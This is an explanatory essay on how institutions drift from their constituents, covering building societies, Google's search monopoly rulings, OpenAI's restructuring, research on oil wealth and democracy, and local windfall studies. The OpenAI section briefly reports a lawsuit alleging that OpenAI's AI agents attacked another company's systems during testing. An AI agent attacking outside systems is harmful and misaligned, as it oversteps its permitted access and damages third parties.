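*The demutualised building societies are no more* (Pack, 2008) quotes a passage from The Independent that overstates the contrast between converted societies and mutuals. The passage says that all the converted societies failed or needed rescue, while Nationwide and 58 other mutuals were "virtually untouched". But Abbey National and Woolwich had lost their independence in ordinary takeovers before the crisis, and several mutuals also got into trouble. Nationwide took over two struggling societies in 2008 and the sound parts of a third, the Dunfermline, in 2009. Britannia merged with the Co-operative Bank that year, and its bad commercial loans later helped bring the bank close to collapse.

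The converted societies still did worse, and Northern Rock's funding suggests one reason. The law required building societies to raise at least half their funds from their members, but this limit no longer applied to Northern Rock once it became a bank. By mid-2007, ordinary savers supplied less than a quarter of its funding. It borrowed most of the rest from financial markets, which let it grow very fast. When those markets froze in August 2007, it had to ask the Bank of England for help. The legal limit had slowed mutuals' growth but protected them by making them depend on their members. However, most of the largest societies had converted, and they might have taken more risks than the small ones even if they had stayed mutual.

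### Search engines paid for by advertisers

People who use a search engine don't own it, and most pay nothing for it. In a 1998 paper describing Google, then a research project at Stanford University, Sergey Brin and Larry Page predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". As an example, they gave a search for "cellular phone" on their own prototype. The top result was a study of how phones distract drivers, which a search engine paid by phone companies would have trouble justifying to them. Brin and Page concluded that there needed to be a competitive search engine that was open and based in a university. Google began selling search advertising in 2000.

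Advertising doesn't have to make a company drift away from its users' interests. Advertisers pay because users are there, so Google loses money if users leave. In Clark and colleagues' terms, users' loyalty is worth a lot to the company, but that protects users only if they have a good alternative. Google paid Apple, Samsung and others more than $26 billion in 2021 to make its search engine the default on phones and browsers, and many users never change the default.

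In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in the text advertisements beside search results. The evidence included a 2020 internal study in which Google found it could make its search results worse without losing revenue. According to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, Google also admitted changing its product without worrying that users might leave, which the judge thought only a monopolist could do.

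The study is good evidence that Google could have neglected its users, but it doesn't establish that it did. Mehta also found that Google had the best search engine in the industry and had kept improving it. He found that Google could charge advertisers more without losing their business, so advertisers didn't benefit as Brin and Page had expected. A company can take more from both users and advertisers when both find it hard to leave.

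The courts have since changed less than the government wanted. *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that in September 2025 Mehta banned exclusive agreements but let Google keep its Chrome browser and continue paying for default placement. By then AI chatbots had become an important part of the case because they gave people another way to find information. The government appealed, and in July 2026 it asked the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly finding, arguing that it won by making a better product. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

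In a separate case about the tools websites use to sell advertising space, Judge Leonie Brinkema also found that Google had broken the law and, in September 2026, declined to break up the company. She ordered it to make its products work closely with rivals' products. The US Department of Justice called this relief substantial in *Department of Justice Again Wins Substantial Relief Against Google* (2026). In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) objected that two judges had now found that Google broke the law and left it able to do so again. His employer, the Open Markets Institute, had filed briefs supporting the government.

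### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, partly so that investors' interests wouldn't determine how it developed AI. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. If OpenAI's constituents are all of humanity, most of them have no vote in it and buy nothing from it. Delaware's attorney general legally represents them, as WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* explains.

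Computing power was expensive, so in 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take investors' money. The subsidiary capped investors' returns, and the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. On 17 November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors also put pressure on the board, and Altman was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Stokel-Walker notes that a later review concluded they had acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about safety. The board had the legal power to fire Altman, but the company couldn't operate without its staff. If AI systems had been doing most of the work, the staff's threat to leave would have put less pressure on the board.

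In December 2024 OpenAI's board proposed to turn the subsidiary into an ordinary public benefit corporation, a company that must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have kept shares but lost control. OpenAI (2024) argued that a successful business would give the nonprofit more money and make it better able to pursue the mission. In the same announcement, which Fortune (2024) quotes, the company wrote that "we once again need to raise more capital than we imagined" and that investors wanted conventional shares. The company argues that a nonprofit that can't afford to build advanced AI will have little influence over it. Its critics reply that the founders chose the original structure so that it would resist investors.

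The attorneys general of Delaware and California spent about a year reviewing the plan and obtained 20 concessions before letting a revised version go ahead in October 2025. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the original plan, compared the three structures in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025):

| | Before the change | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
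|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the business | None | Appoints directors, can remove them, and approves safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the company's value grows tenfold in 15 years |

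Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, emphasised in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business and holds a stake worth about $130 billion. He also said that the changes the attorneys general had asked for made OpenAI better. Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan, but still contrary to the mission. It regretted that commercial goals had risen "from means to end", in effect a charge of goal displacement. It also warned that the Foundation's right to extra shares could make it favour speed when caution would serve the public better.

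Formal oversight clearly made a difference, since the first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. It's less clear how well the remaining control works. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the deal, reports that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, and that one of the other two joined in September 2026, about six weeks before a deadline set by the agreement with California. Those nine have to protect the mission as Foundation directors and the company's investors as company directors. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that selling shares wouldn't necessarily weaken the Foundation's legal position, because a special class of stock lets it control the board even if it sells its whole 26% stake.

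The Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave away about $41 million that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is about 25 cents for every $1,000 it held. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation had received its new stake only two months earlier and has promised to spend $25 billion on health and on protecting society from AI's risks. In May 2026, a jury rejected a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

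Under OpenAI's rules, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but the Foundation's safety committee can halt the release. In November 2026 California sued the company and the Foundation after OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company's systems during testing. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If the state proves this, the Foundation will have to explain why it didn't use its powers to intervene.

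## Statistics on oil wealth and democracy across countries

Statistics can cover oil producers that historians seldom write about, such as Gabon and Trinidad and Tobago. For more than twenty years, researchers have tested with them the political resource curse, the claim that oil or mineral wealth makes democracy or accountable government less likely. They still disagree about whether it exists, even though several have used the same data.

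### The first worldwide test

Until 2001, most of the evidence came from case studies of the Middle East, where nearly every government was authoritarian, so it was hard to tell what difference oil made. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, looked at 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He measured each country's reliance on oil by its exports of oil, gas and coal as a share of GDP. He measured democracy by Polity scores, which rate how a country chooses its leaders and what limits their power, converted to a scale from 0 to 10. He tested whether countries that relied more on fuel exports were less democratic five years later. He controlled for how democratic they had been at the start, their income, the Muslim share of their population, and whether they belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

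Countries that relied more on fuel exports were less democratic. In 1995, fuel exports were about 45% of GDP in Kuwait and Nigeria, and the model implies that this reliance lowered each country's democracy score by about 1.5 points. It also implies that oil harms democracy more in poor countries. A new field exporting $10 billion of oil a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if average income were $800 a head, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000. Exports of food and other farm products showed no such effect. Rentier state theory predicts this difference, because farming employs many people and its income goes mostly to them rather than to the government.

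Ross tested three explanations by adding a measure of each to the model. If oil harmed democracy by keeping taxes low, for example, controlling for taxes should shrink the association between oil and autocracy. Doing so shrank it by 17%, while controlling for government spending shrank it by 7% and for military spending by 6%. He found only weak support for the idea that oil makes a country rich without moving people into the industrial and service jobs that give workers bargaining power. The tests therefore left most of the association unexplained, and Ross called them suggestive.

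His measure of oil, exports as a share of GDP, partly reflects poverty, and poor countries tend to be less democratic anyway. Suppose two countries each export $1,000 of oil per person, and the rest of the economy produces $1,000 per person in one and $19,000 in the other. Oil exports are 50% of GDP in the first country and 5% in the second. To avoid this problem, many later studies used the value of oil produced per person. Neither measure shows how much of a government's budget comes from oil, which is what fiscal independence depends on.

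### Comparing a country with its own past

Kuwait differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) objected that such differences, many of them impossible to measure, could have produced the whole association between oil wealth and authoritarian rule.

Differences in democracy between countries with and without oil may be older than the oil. Suppose one country has oil and scores 10 out of 100 for democracy, while its neighbour has no oil and scores 50. A researcher who compares them might conclude that oil lowers a country's score by 40 points. But if they also scored 10 and 50 before anyone found the oil, the gap must have some other cause, such as a long history of absolute monarchy. Country fixed effects deal with this by giving each country its own baseline, so that the analysis uses only changes within countries.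 The oil country's score didn't change when the oil was found, so the estimated effect of oil is zero. The method removes the effect of everything about a country that stays constant, including things nobody has thought of, but it can't remove the effect of causes that change over time.

Ross had tried this himself. He reported in a footnote that with fixed effects, oil no longer had a statistically significant association with democracy.

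Haber and Menaldo assembled data from 1800 to 2006 to observe countries before and after they had oil. Their main test covered 163 countries. They found no sign that growing reliance on resources made countries more authoritarian, and many of their tests suggested a "resource blessing". They also plotted the histories of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Only 8 looked cursed, while 19 looked blessed and 26 showed no clear pattern.

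### The nationalisations of the 1970s

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data and argued that its two-century span had hidden the effect, because countries produced hardly any oil for most of that time. No country produced $100 of oil per person, in 2007 dollars, until Mexico did in 1918. Four countries had reached that level by 1949, and 49 by 2006.

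For much of the twentieth century, foreign companies also took most of the rent. Seven of them, including the forerunners of Exxon, Chevron and BP, controlled the shipping and marketing of almost all the world's oil, and in most producing countries they owned or controlled the firms that extracted it. In the 1960s and 1970s, governments renegotiated their contracts with the companies and then seized the companies' assets, most often between 1973 and 1976. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

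Andersen and Ross calculated how likely countries were to become democratic in any one year, before and after this change:

| | Oil income under $100 a head | Over $100 | Under $500 | Over $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.66% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 3.51% | 0.74% |

Until 1980, oil made almost no difference to whether autocracies became democratic. After that, autocracies with little or no oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at nearly five times the rate of the larger producers. At those rates, about 31% of autocracies with under $100 of oil per person would become democratic within ten years, compared with 15% of those above that level and 7% of those with over $500.

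The oil producers' rate hardly changed, going from 1.74% to 1.56%. A researcher who looked only at them might conclude that oil revenue had no effect. Andersen and Ross raise this objection to the 53 country histories, which had no control group. In the invented example, suppose that by 2000 the oil country has risen from 10 to 20 and its neighbour from 50 to 90. Compared only with its own past, the oil country has gained 10 points, so oil looks harmless or even helpful. But the neighbour gained 40, and if the oil country would also have gained 40 without oil, then oil reduced its gain by 30 points. The real oil states also became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but the other countries gained much more.

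The missing control group can't explain all of Haber and Menaldo's results, because their main test included countries without oil and another compared oil states with neighbours in the same region. However, these tests assumed that oil had the same effect in every period. When Andersen and Ross allowed the effect to differ after 1980, more oil was associated with less democracy in the later period, even with country fixed effects. They also measured changes over five years instead of one, because governments of oil states can use savings or loans to cover a bad year. This made the estimated effect almost five times as large.

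The size of the effect is uncertain. Andersen and Ross considered a rise in oil income of about $2,600 per person. This rise is associated with a loss of 1 point out of 100 in a country's democracy score over the next five years if the later period starts after 1980, but 4.7 points if it starts after 1984. In both cases, oil explains only a few per cent of the variation in oil producers' scores over time.

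Andersen and Ross write that they "cannot prove" nationalisation was the cause, because the data on when each government took control were not reliable enough. Oil prices also roughly quadrupled in 1973–74, while governments' share of the profits only about doubled, so higher prices may have added more to government revenue than nationalisation did. Starting in the 1980s, many autocracies outside the oil states also fell, and Andersen and Ross think that oil money helped rulers withstand the pressure. If so, oil could have made little difference in earlier decades, when few autocracies faced such pressure.

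The price explanation is no threat to the idea that fiscal independence matters, because higher prices and nationalisation both gave governments more money of their own. The timing is harder to square with the idea that having oil is enough to do the damage. Several countries had been large producers for decades, and before the 1980s they became democratic about as often as anyone else. The association appeared only once governments were collecting most of the money. (For AI, the comparable question is whether governments or companies collect the profits.)

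Two other pieces of evidence support this reading. Haber and Menaldo had found figures for 18 countries on the share of government revenue that came from resources, the best measure of fiscal independence. In that small group, too, Andersen and Ross found a shift after 1980 towards less democracy where the share was higher. Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal compared Russia and four other mineral-rich former Soviet states. They concluded that oil led to harmful political outcomes only where the state dominated the industry, according to *Revisiting the oil and democracy nexus* (Bergougui and Murshed, 2020).

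### Dictatorships that drop out of the data

Most studies of oil and democracy leave out a country for any year in which one of its figures is missing. Dictatorships publish fewer statistics than democracies, so they are left out more often. *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate* (Lall, 2017) attributes much of the disagreement over whether oil wealth hinders democracy to this practice.

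Lall filled in the missing data with a method called multiple imputation. Suppose a country didn't report its income in 1985. A computer draws several plausible values for the missing number, based on the country's other figures and the patterns among all countries. The researcher runs the analysis once with each value and combines the results. If the values differ a lot, the final estimate becomes less certain, so it reflects the uncertainty in the guesses.

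Filling in the missing data undermined the results on both sides. Ross's original analysis had left out 42 of 157 countries, mostly autocracies with little or no oil, which count against the theory. When they were included, the association between oil and autocracy fell to a fifth of its original size in one version of his model and lost statistical significance in the two others, which allowed for differences between regions. Haber and Menaldo's main test had left out cases that support the theory. It was missing two-thirds of the possible observations, including those for 33 oil-producing autocracies, among them every major producer that had never become democratic. Once Lall filled those gaps, the slight evidence that oil helps democracy disappeared. Andersen and Ross's finding held up, and the shift after 1980 became almost 40% larger.

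The method depends on predicting the missing figures from the recorded ones. Lall shows that missing data are closely correlated with low democracy scores, which the data sets record, so he expects any remaining bias to be small. But a dictator may hide a figure because it is unusual, and then patterns in other countries' data won't reveal it. Lall also gives little weight to the results for revenue shares, because he would have had to fill in the figures for almost every country.

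Fixed effects can also discard stable dictatorships. When the outcome is whether a country is a democracy, the standard version of the method drops every country that never switches. Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014), in *The Political Resource Curse*, found that this would remove half of their 166 countries, including 58 permanent autocracies. Saudi Arabia would be dropped, even though an oil-rich monarchy that never becomes democratic is what the theory predicts. Wiens and his colleagues kept these countries by using a different model, which assumes that unmeasured differences between countries are unrelated to their oil. Haber and Menaldo's original objection was that they probably are related. A standard check found no evidence against the assumption, but researchers can't fully test it, so they have to choose between relying on it and losing the most relevant countries.

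Kristopher Ramsay tried to avoid the choice by using natural disasters, in a study that Lall also re-examined. An earthquake or a hurricane can push up the price of oil, which raises the income of producers elsewhere for reasons unrelated to their politics. Among 48 oil producers between 1968 and 2002, higher oil income caused by these price rises was associated with less democracy, and the result held after Lall filled in the gaps in the data. Haber and Menaldo replied that the biggest exporters change their output to steady the price, so their income isn't random.

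### The Arabian Peninsula

The political scientists Smith and Waldner make the strongest recent challenge to the resource curse in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021). They argue that the curse, if it exists at all, is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They had previously warned that a list of today's countries includes only those that survived. They consider the small Gulf states an example of this problem, and when they correct for it, they find no evidence of a political resource curse.

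Much of the association between oil and autocracy depends on these monarchies. When Ross added a marker for the Arabian Peninsula to his model in 2001, the association shrank by about 60%, although it remained statistically significant. Six of the 11 countries that Andersen and Ross list as producing more than $500 of oil per person in 1970 are on the Peninsula. In a group that small, it is hard to separate the effects of oil from those of monarchy, British protection and a shared history.

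Smith and Waldner also note that oil producers elsewhere have followed different political paths since the early 1980s. Those in Latin America became democratic. Most of those in Africa moved some way towards democracy and then stalled or slipped back, while in Southeast Asia some became democratic and others stayed firmly autocratic. Mexico and Indonesia, both major producers with long-standing authoritarian governments, became democracies around the end of the twentieth century. Smith and Waldner attribute these differences to each regime's institutions and the groups that supported it, and suggest oil may even have helped some new democracies last.

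It is less clear that the monarchies should be left out. If oil has kept Kuwait and Qatar separate states under their old ruling families, then it has had a large political effect, though a different one from slowing progress towards democracy. They are also among the countries with the most oil income per person. A theory about governments that can do without their citizens' taxes applies much more to Qatar than to Mexico, where oil income never covered all government spending. Leaving out the Arabian Peninsula makes the comparison between countries fairer, but it also removes most of the governments that come close to needing no taxes.

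Bergougui and Murshed's study of 95 developing countries likewise found that the association between oil wealth and democracy varied by region. Oil wealth went with less democracy overall, but the association also changed with the strength of the rule of law, and with whether they measured how much oil a country had or how much its economy relied on oil.

### Windfalls in weak and strong autocracies

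If oil money helps rulers resist their opponents, a sudden increase in it should matter most to rulers who are at some risk of losing power. Caselli and Tesei (2011), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, tested this using changes in the world price of each country's main export, such as oil, copper or coffee. Few countries produce enough of any commodity to move its world price, so a price rise is mostly luck. These windfalls had no effect on the political system in democracies. They made moderately entrenched autocracies such as Nigeria more autocratic, but had almost no effect in deeply entrenched ones such as Saudi Arabia.

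Caselli and Tesei explain the pattern with a model in which a ruler can spend money to stay in power, for example by buying votes or jailing opponents. If he spends *B*, a challenger succeeds with probability *p*(*B*) = Ω × exp(−δ*B*), where Ω is the challenger's chance in a fair contest and δ measures how well the spending works. Each extra unit of spending therefore lowers the challenger's chance by less than the one before.

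Suppose that a challenger would win a fair contest 40% of the time, and that the ruler can spend money to stay in power only in steps of 10 units, each of which halves that chance, to 20%, then 10%, then 5%. The first step lowers his risk of losing office by 20 percentage points, so it is worth taking only if keeping office is worth more than 50 units to him. The second lowers it by 10 points and is worth taking only above 100 units, and the third only above 200. If a windfall raises the value of office from 20 to 40, he still spends nothing and accepts fair contests. If it raises the value from 90 to 110, he doubles his spending from 10 units to 20. If he is already secure and the value rises from 220 to 240, his spending stays at 30.

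In Caselli and Tesei's model, a country is a democracy because holding office isn't worth using unfair means to keep. They add that politicians who can earn a good living outside politics have less to lose from defeat, which may be why Norway's oil did no harm. Wiens thinks that democracies withstand oil money because voters, courts and parliaments can already limit what a leader does with it. Both explanations fit the finding that windfalls don't affect democracies, but Wiens would expect a democracy to survive even an enormous windfall. In Caselli and Tesei's model, a large enough windfall can tempt any government to use unfair means to stay in power, and strong institutions help only if they make that harder or more expensive.

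### Whether oil harms democracies

Researchers agree more about oil's effect on autocracies than about its effect on democracies. Ross (2015), reviewing hundreds of studies, found "robust evidence" that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Schmoll and Swenson write in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* that researchers still disagree about whether a curse exists, but that substantial evidence shows large oil wealth stabilising authoritarian rule. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, think the field may be further from consensus than it was a decade earlier.

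Wiens and his colleagues estimate how much reliance on resources affects an autocracy's chance of becoming a democracy. If a country relies on resources as heavily as Saudi Arabia and has a 5% chance of being a democracy next year, increasing its reliance by a tenth lowers that chance to 4.4%. If the increase is permanent, the chance ten years later is about 2.3%. For a country like Egypt, which relies on resources much less, doubling its reliance lowers a 5% chance only to 3.8%.

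Countries whose oil is running out also provide some evidence that fiscal independence matters. Their governments have tended to become more democratic after production peaked, a date that is hard to predict.

Researchers disagree about how oil wealth affects the stability of democracies. Kevin Morrison argued in 2009 that oil and other non-tax revenue make both democracies and dictatorships more stable, because the government can keep taxes low and buy off discontent. Wiens and his colleagues found no effect on whether democracies survive. Ross argued in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that oil helps whoever is in office, and that in a weak democracy this can give a leader enough money to dismantle the limits on his power.

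Lall's re-examination supports Ross. Morrison's analysis had left out moves towards autocracy in 60 oil producers. Once Lall filled in the gaps, revenue from state-owned companies, which in many of these countries comes from oil, was associated with less stable democracies, though the result was barely statistically significant. Ross's result needed little correction because little of his data was missing. Democracies with more oil were more likely to break down, but only after 1980.

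Lall suggests that the danger may be limited to poor democracies, since the association is significant only for countries with incomes below $5,000 a head. That inference is shaky because the estimated effect is about the same size in richer democracies, though so few of them have broken down that it could easily be due to chance. The finding of no effect by Wiens and his colleagues has a similar weakness, because every country in their most resource-dependent group, where resources averaged at least a quarter of GDP, was an autocracy. They could estimate the effect of such heavy reliance on a democracy only by extrapolating from democracies that relied on resources much less.

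Nearly all of these studies also measure forms of explicit control, such as whether a country stays a democracy or how it scores on a scale of elections and limits on power. A government that kept its elections but took longer to repair a bridge would score the same, so a finding of no effect in democracies doesn't rule out drift. Smith and Waldner describe one study that looked for subtler changes in US states, going back to the late 1920s. Where oil and coal brought in more money, taxes were lower and elections for governor were less competitive, with sitting governors winning by wider margins. But the governors might have won by more because voters were happy with their low taxes.

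## Local governments that received windfalls

Studies of towns can detect changes that national democracy scores miss, because local records cover classrooms, water supplies and inflated invoices. Towns in one country also share a constitution, courts, a currency and much of their history, so they are easier to compare than countries. Which towns get extra money often depends on a population formula, a steep river or the position of an offshore oilfield, and mayors have little influence over these.

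### Brazilian towns on either side of a line

Brazil's federal government gives each municipality a grant that depends on its state and its population bracket. In municipalities with fewer than about 50,000 people, this grant supplies 40% of revenue, while local taxes supply only 6%. The grant jumps from one bracket to the next. The lowest bracket ends at about 10,190 people, so a town of 10,300 should get noticeably more than a town of 10,100 in the same state.

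Regression discontinuity uses such jumps to estimate the effect of a grant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that towns with fewer than 10,000 people get 3 million reais and larger ones get 4 million. Auditors find serious corruption in 35% of towns with 8,000 people and 51% of towns with 12,000. Some of this 16-point gap may not be due to the grant, since larger towns could be more corrupt anyway. So a researcher fits one trend to the towns below 10,000 people and another to the towns above. If corruption rises by 2 points per thousand people on both sides, the trend for smaller towns reaches 39% at 10,000 people and the trend for larger towns starts at 47%. The 8-point difference is the effect of the larger grant, because towns of 9,990 and 10,010 people should otherwise be much alike.

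The actual formula wasn't always followed, and some towns received the wrong grant. If crossing the line raised the average payment by only half a million reais, the 8-point jump would imply an effect of 16 points per million. This correction nearly doubled the estimates in *The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2013), which has the same title as the cross-country study by Wiens and colleagues.

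Brollo and her colleagues studied seven of these population thresholds and found no sign that towns had inflated the official population estimates to cross them. They measured corruption using federal audits that began in 2003. A public lottery picks the towns to audit, and auditors look for rigged contracts, overpriced purchases and missing receipts.

| | Average | Effect of a 10% larger grant |
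|---|---|---|
| Mayors with any irregularity, including possible bad administration | 79% | +4.7 points |
| Mayors with severe irregularities | 46% | +7.3 points |
| Challengers with a college degree | 44% | −2.7 points |
| Mayors who win when they seek re-election | 59% | +4 points |

A bigger budget gives a mayor more to steal, but the share of audited money involved in severe irregularities also rose, by 0.9 percentage points from an average of about 2%. Most of the audited money came from other federal programmes, so the larger grant seems to have made mayors less careful with public money in general.

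Brollo and colleagues explain this with a model in which voters can see public services but not theft. A mayor who steals 10 from a budget of 100 delivers 10% less than an honest one, and looks 10% less competent. With a budget of 200, the same theft cuts services by only 5%, so the mayor can steal more before voters notice. They also assume that educated people have more to lose from getting caught. Easier theft therefore attracts less educated candidates, and weaker rivals let the mayor steal even more.

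The timing of the audits allowed a partial test of this explanation, because a lottery determined whether a town learned its results before or after an election. Exposure before the election made corrupt mayors less likely to win another term, mostly because they didn't run again. But a substantially larger grant reduced this effect by 17% to 40%, depending on the measure of corruption.

The model requires only a larger budget, so a mayor could hide the same theft if the money came from local taxes. These towns also already raised little tax. The study is good evidence that more money can corrupt a local government, but it doesn't show what happens when a government stops needing its taxpayers.

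### What offshore oil paid for

An oilfield on land can bring a town jobs and new businesses as well as royalties, which makes the effect of the royalties hard to isolate. In *Do oil windfalls improve living standards?*, Caselli and Michaels (2013) studied Brazilian municipalities, whose royalties came mainly from Petrobras, the national oil company. They found that offshore oil had no effect on the rest of the local economy, so it is a good way to measure the effect of royalties alone.

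Municipalities with more oil had higher revenue and reported spending more on a range of public services. But surveys and administrative records showed that services, infrastructure and household incomes improved less than this spending would suggest, if at all. In the 2009 version of the study, Caselli and Michaels also used news reports and federal police data, and found more allegations of illegal activity involving mayors where oil output was very large. This may only be because reporters and police pay more attention to a town that has suddenly become rich, but that wouldn't explain why services improved so little.

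Joana Monteiro and Claudio Ferraz, who also studied Brazil's offshore royalties, reported in 2010 that mayors in oil towns had a large advantage in the first two elections after the boom began, but that it later disappeared even though the royalties were still growing. If voters eventually stop rewarding mayors for money that brings few services, a windfall's political effect may be temporary and so not count as drift.

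### Local taxes compared with grants and royalties

To find out whether the source of a government's money matters, researchers have to compare a windfall with the same amount of tax revenue. Gadenne (2017), in *Tax Me, but Spend Wisely?*, made this comparison in Brazil. In 1998 the national development bank began offering municipalities cheap loans to improve their tax offices. The municipalities used the loans to update property registers, pursue arrears and make taxes easier to pay. Each municipality chose when to apply, but its wait for a loan, from a couple of months to four years, depended largely on the bank.

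Tax revenue rose only once a municipality received the loan, not when it applied, which suggests that the loans caused the increase, not just a mayor's new enthusiasm for collecting taxes. On average, municipalities in the programme collected about 10 reais more per person each year. A municipality gained a similar amount, 12 to 14 reais, when its population crossed a grant threshold, and it could spend either kind of money equally freely.

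| | Extra 10 reais per person from local taxes | Extra 10 reais per person from the federal grant |
|---|---|---|
| Classrooms in use | 4–5% more | No detectable change |
| Quality of school facilities | About a tenth of a standard deviation better | No detectable change |
| Number of health units | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Total spending | About 10 reais more | About 10 reais more |

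Municipalities spent the extra grant money, but not on school buildings. The audits suggest that some of it went to corruption. Gadenne found no sign that this happened with extra tax revenue.

Municipalities that joined the programme were larger and richer than most, so they might have spent money from any source better. Gadenne therefore looked separately at the few that had both joined the programme and been eligible for the grant jumps, and again found that only tax revenue improved schools. The result also held within a single mayor's time in office, so it can't depend on grants attracting worse politicians.

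One possible reason is that people know when they start paying more tax, but few could work out how large a grant their town should receive. Gadenne found a clear difference between the effects of taxes and grants in towns without a local radio station, but not in towns with one. Towns with radio stations differ in other ways too, so this is only suggestive evidence for that explanation.

The programme also seems to have raised money mainly by bringing in people who hadn't been paying. The city of Nova Iguaçu doubled its number of registered properties in three years, then cut its average property tax rate by nearly half. Councils may have built classrooms because these new taxpayers wanted better schools, even if existing taxpayers demanded no more than before.

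Olson's theory also fits the result, because a ruler who collects a larger share of people's income has more reason to help them earn more. But future tax revenue is unlikely to have been the mayors' main motive, because a classroom takes many years to raise anyone's taxable income and Brazilian mayors can serve at most two four-year terms in a row.

*Natural Resource Rents, Local Taxes, and Government Performance* (Martinez 2025) compares the effects of property tax and oil royalties on local public services in Colombia. Property tax revenue rises when officials update the land register, and royalties rise with the world oil price. Extra tax revenue improved education, health and water services more than the same amount of royalties did, even though the law reserved the royalties for those services. Requiring governments to spend money on schools evidently doesn't ensure that the schools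 improve much.

Extra property tax also made mayors less likely to face disciplinary prosecution, while extra royalties made them more likely to face it, especially for misconduct over public spending. In an earlier version of the study, Martinez suggested that voters may not know or care what happens to money that didn't come from them. Researchers have tested that idea directly in experiments with taxpayers.

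### Hydropower income in Norway

Norwegian municipalities run nurseries, schools and care homes. Municipalities affected by hydropower development also receive taxes from power companies and the right to buy some of the electricity cheaply. In 2007 Bykle, a municipality of 902 people, had revenue of 108,600 kroner per person, adjusted for local costs, and about half of it came from hydropower. The average municipality had 30,400.

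Borge, Parmer and Torvik (2015), in *Local natural resource curse?*, measured each municipality's efficiency by dividing an index of the quantity and quality of six local services by the municipality's spending on them. They used steep rivers, rainfall and the national electricity price to isolate changes in revenue that councils couldn't control, because a wasteful council might raise taxes or seek larger grants to make up for its waste.

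An extra 1,000 kroner per person, about $165, lowered efficiency by 2.6 points on a scale with an average of about 100. Residents can still get more services when efficiency falls. If a council spends 10% more and provides 5% more schooling and care, its efficiency falls from 100 to about 95. Efficiency was more than a point higher when the mayor and deputy mayor came from opposing political blocs, perhaps because they kept a closer eye on each other.

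Borge and colleagues also found that hydropower income did, if anything, less harm than other revenue. An extra 1,000 kroner from hydropower lowered efficiency by 3.0 points, compared with 3.9 for the same amount from other sources. Hydropower looked more harmful when they compared different municipalities instead of following each one over time. Haber and Menaldo found the same kind of reversal for oil when they compared countries with their own past.

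The finding suggests that efficiency fell because municipalities had more money, not because the money was untaxed. Borge and colleagues think it casts doubt on rentier state theory, but they call the test preliminary because they could not isolate changes in other revenue.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that residents can't bargain with their council over much of the "other" revenue, which included central government grants and income and wealth taxes whose rates the central government largely sets. The study therefore didn't really compare a windfall with taxes that residents might withhold. Gadenne and Martinez each came closer to making that comparison, and both found that the source of the revenue mattered.

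These results are compatible. Extra money from any source can make a council less careful, while money from local taxpayers still buys more than the same amount from a windfall. Gadenne and Martinez measured how much services improved, whereas Borge and colleagues measured services per krone spent, which can fall even while services improve.

### Windfalls that helped residents

Stephan Litschig and Kevin Morrison found that Brazil's federal grants did increase schooling and literacy in the 1980s. Gadenne repeated their analysis with grants from the early 2000s and found no benefit. The earlier windfalls were much larger, at about 2.5% of the local economy in rural areas, compared with less than 0.3% later. Municipalities also had much less money of their own in the 1980s, and more adults couldn't read. A windfall may do more good where needs are urgent and the council has little other money.

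In Colombia, a 2012 reform took much of the royalty money away from producing areas and spread it across the country. *Blessing a Curse?* reports that the reform reduced poverty and improved incomes, housing, health and education. It attributes these gains to the state's greater capacity to get things done.

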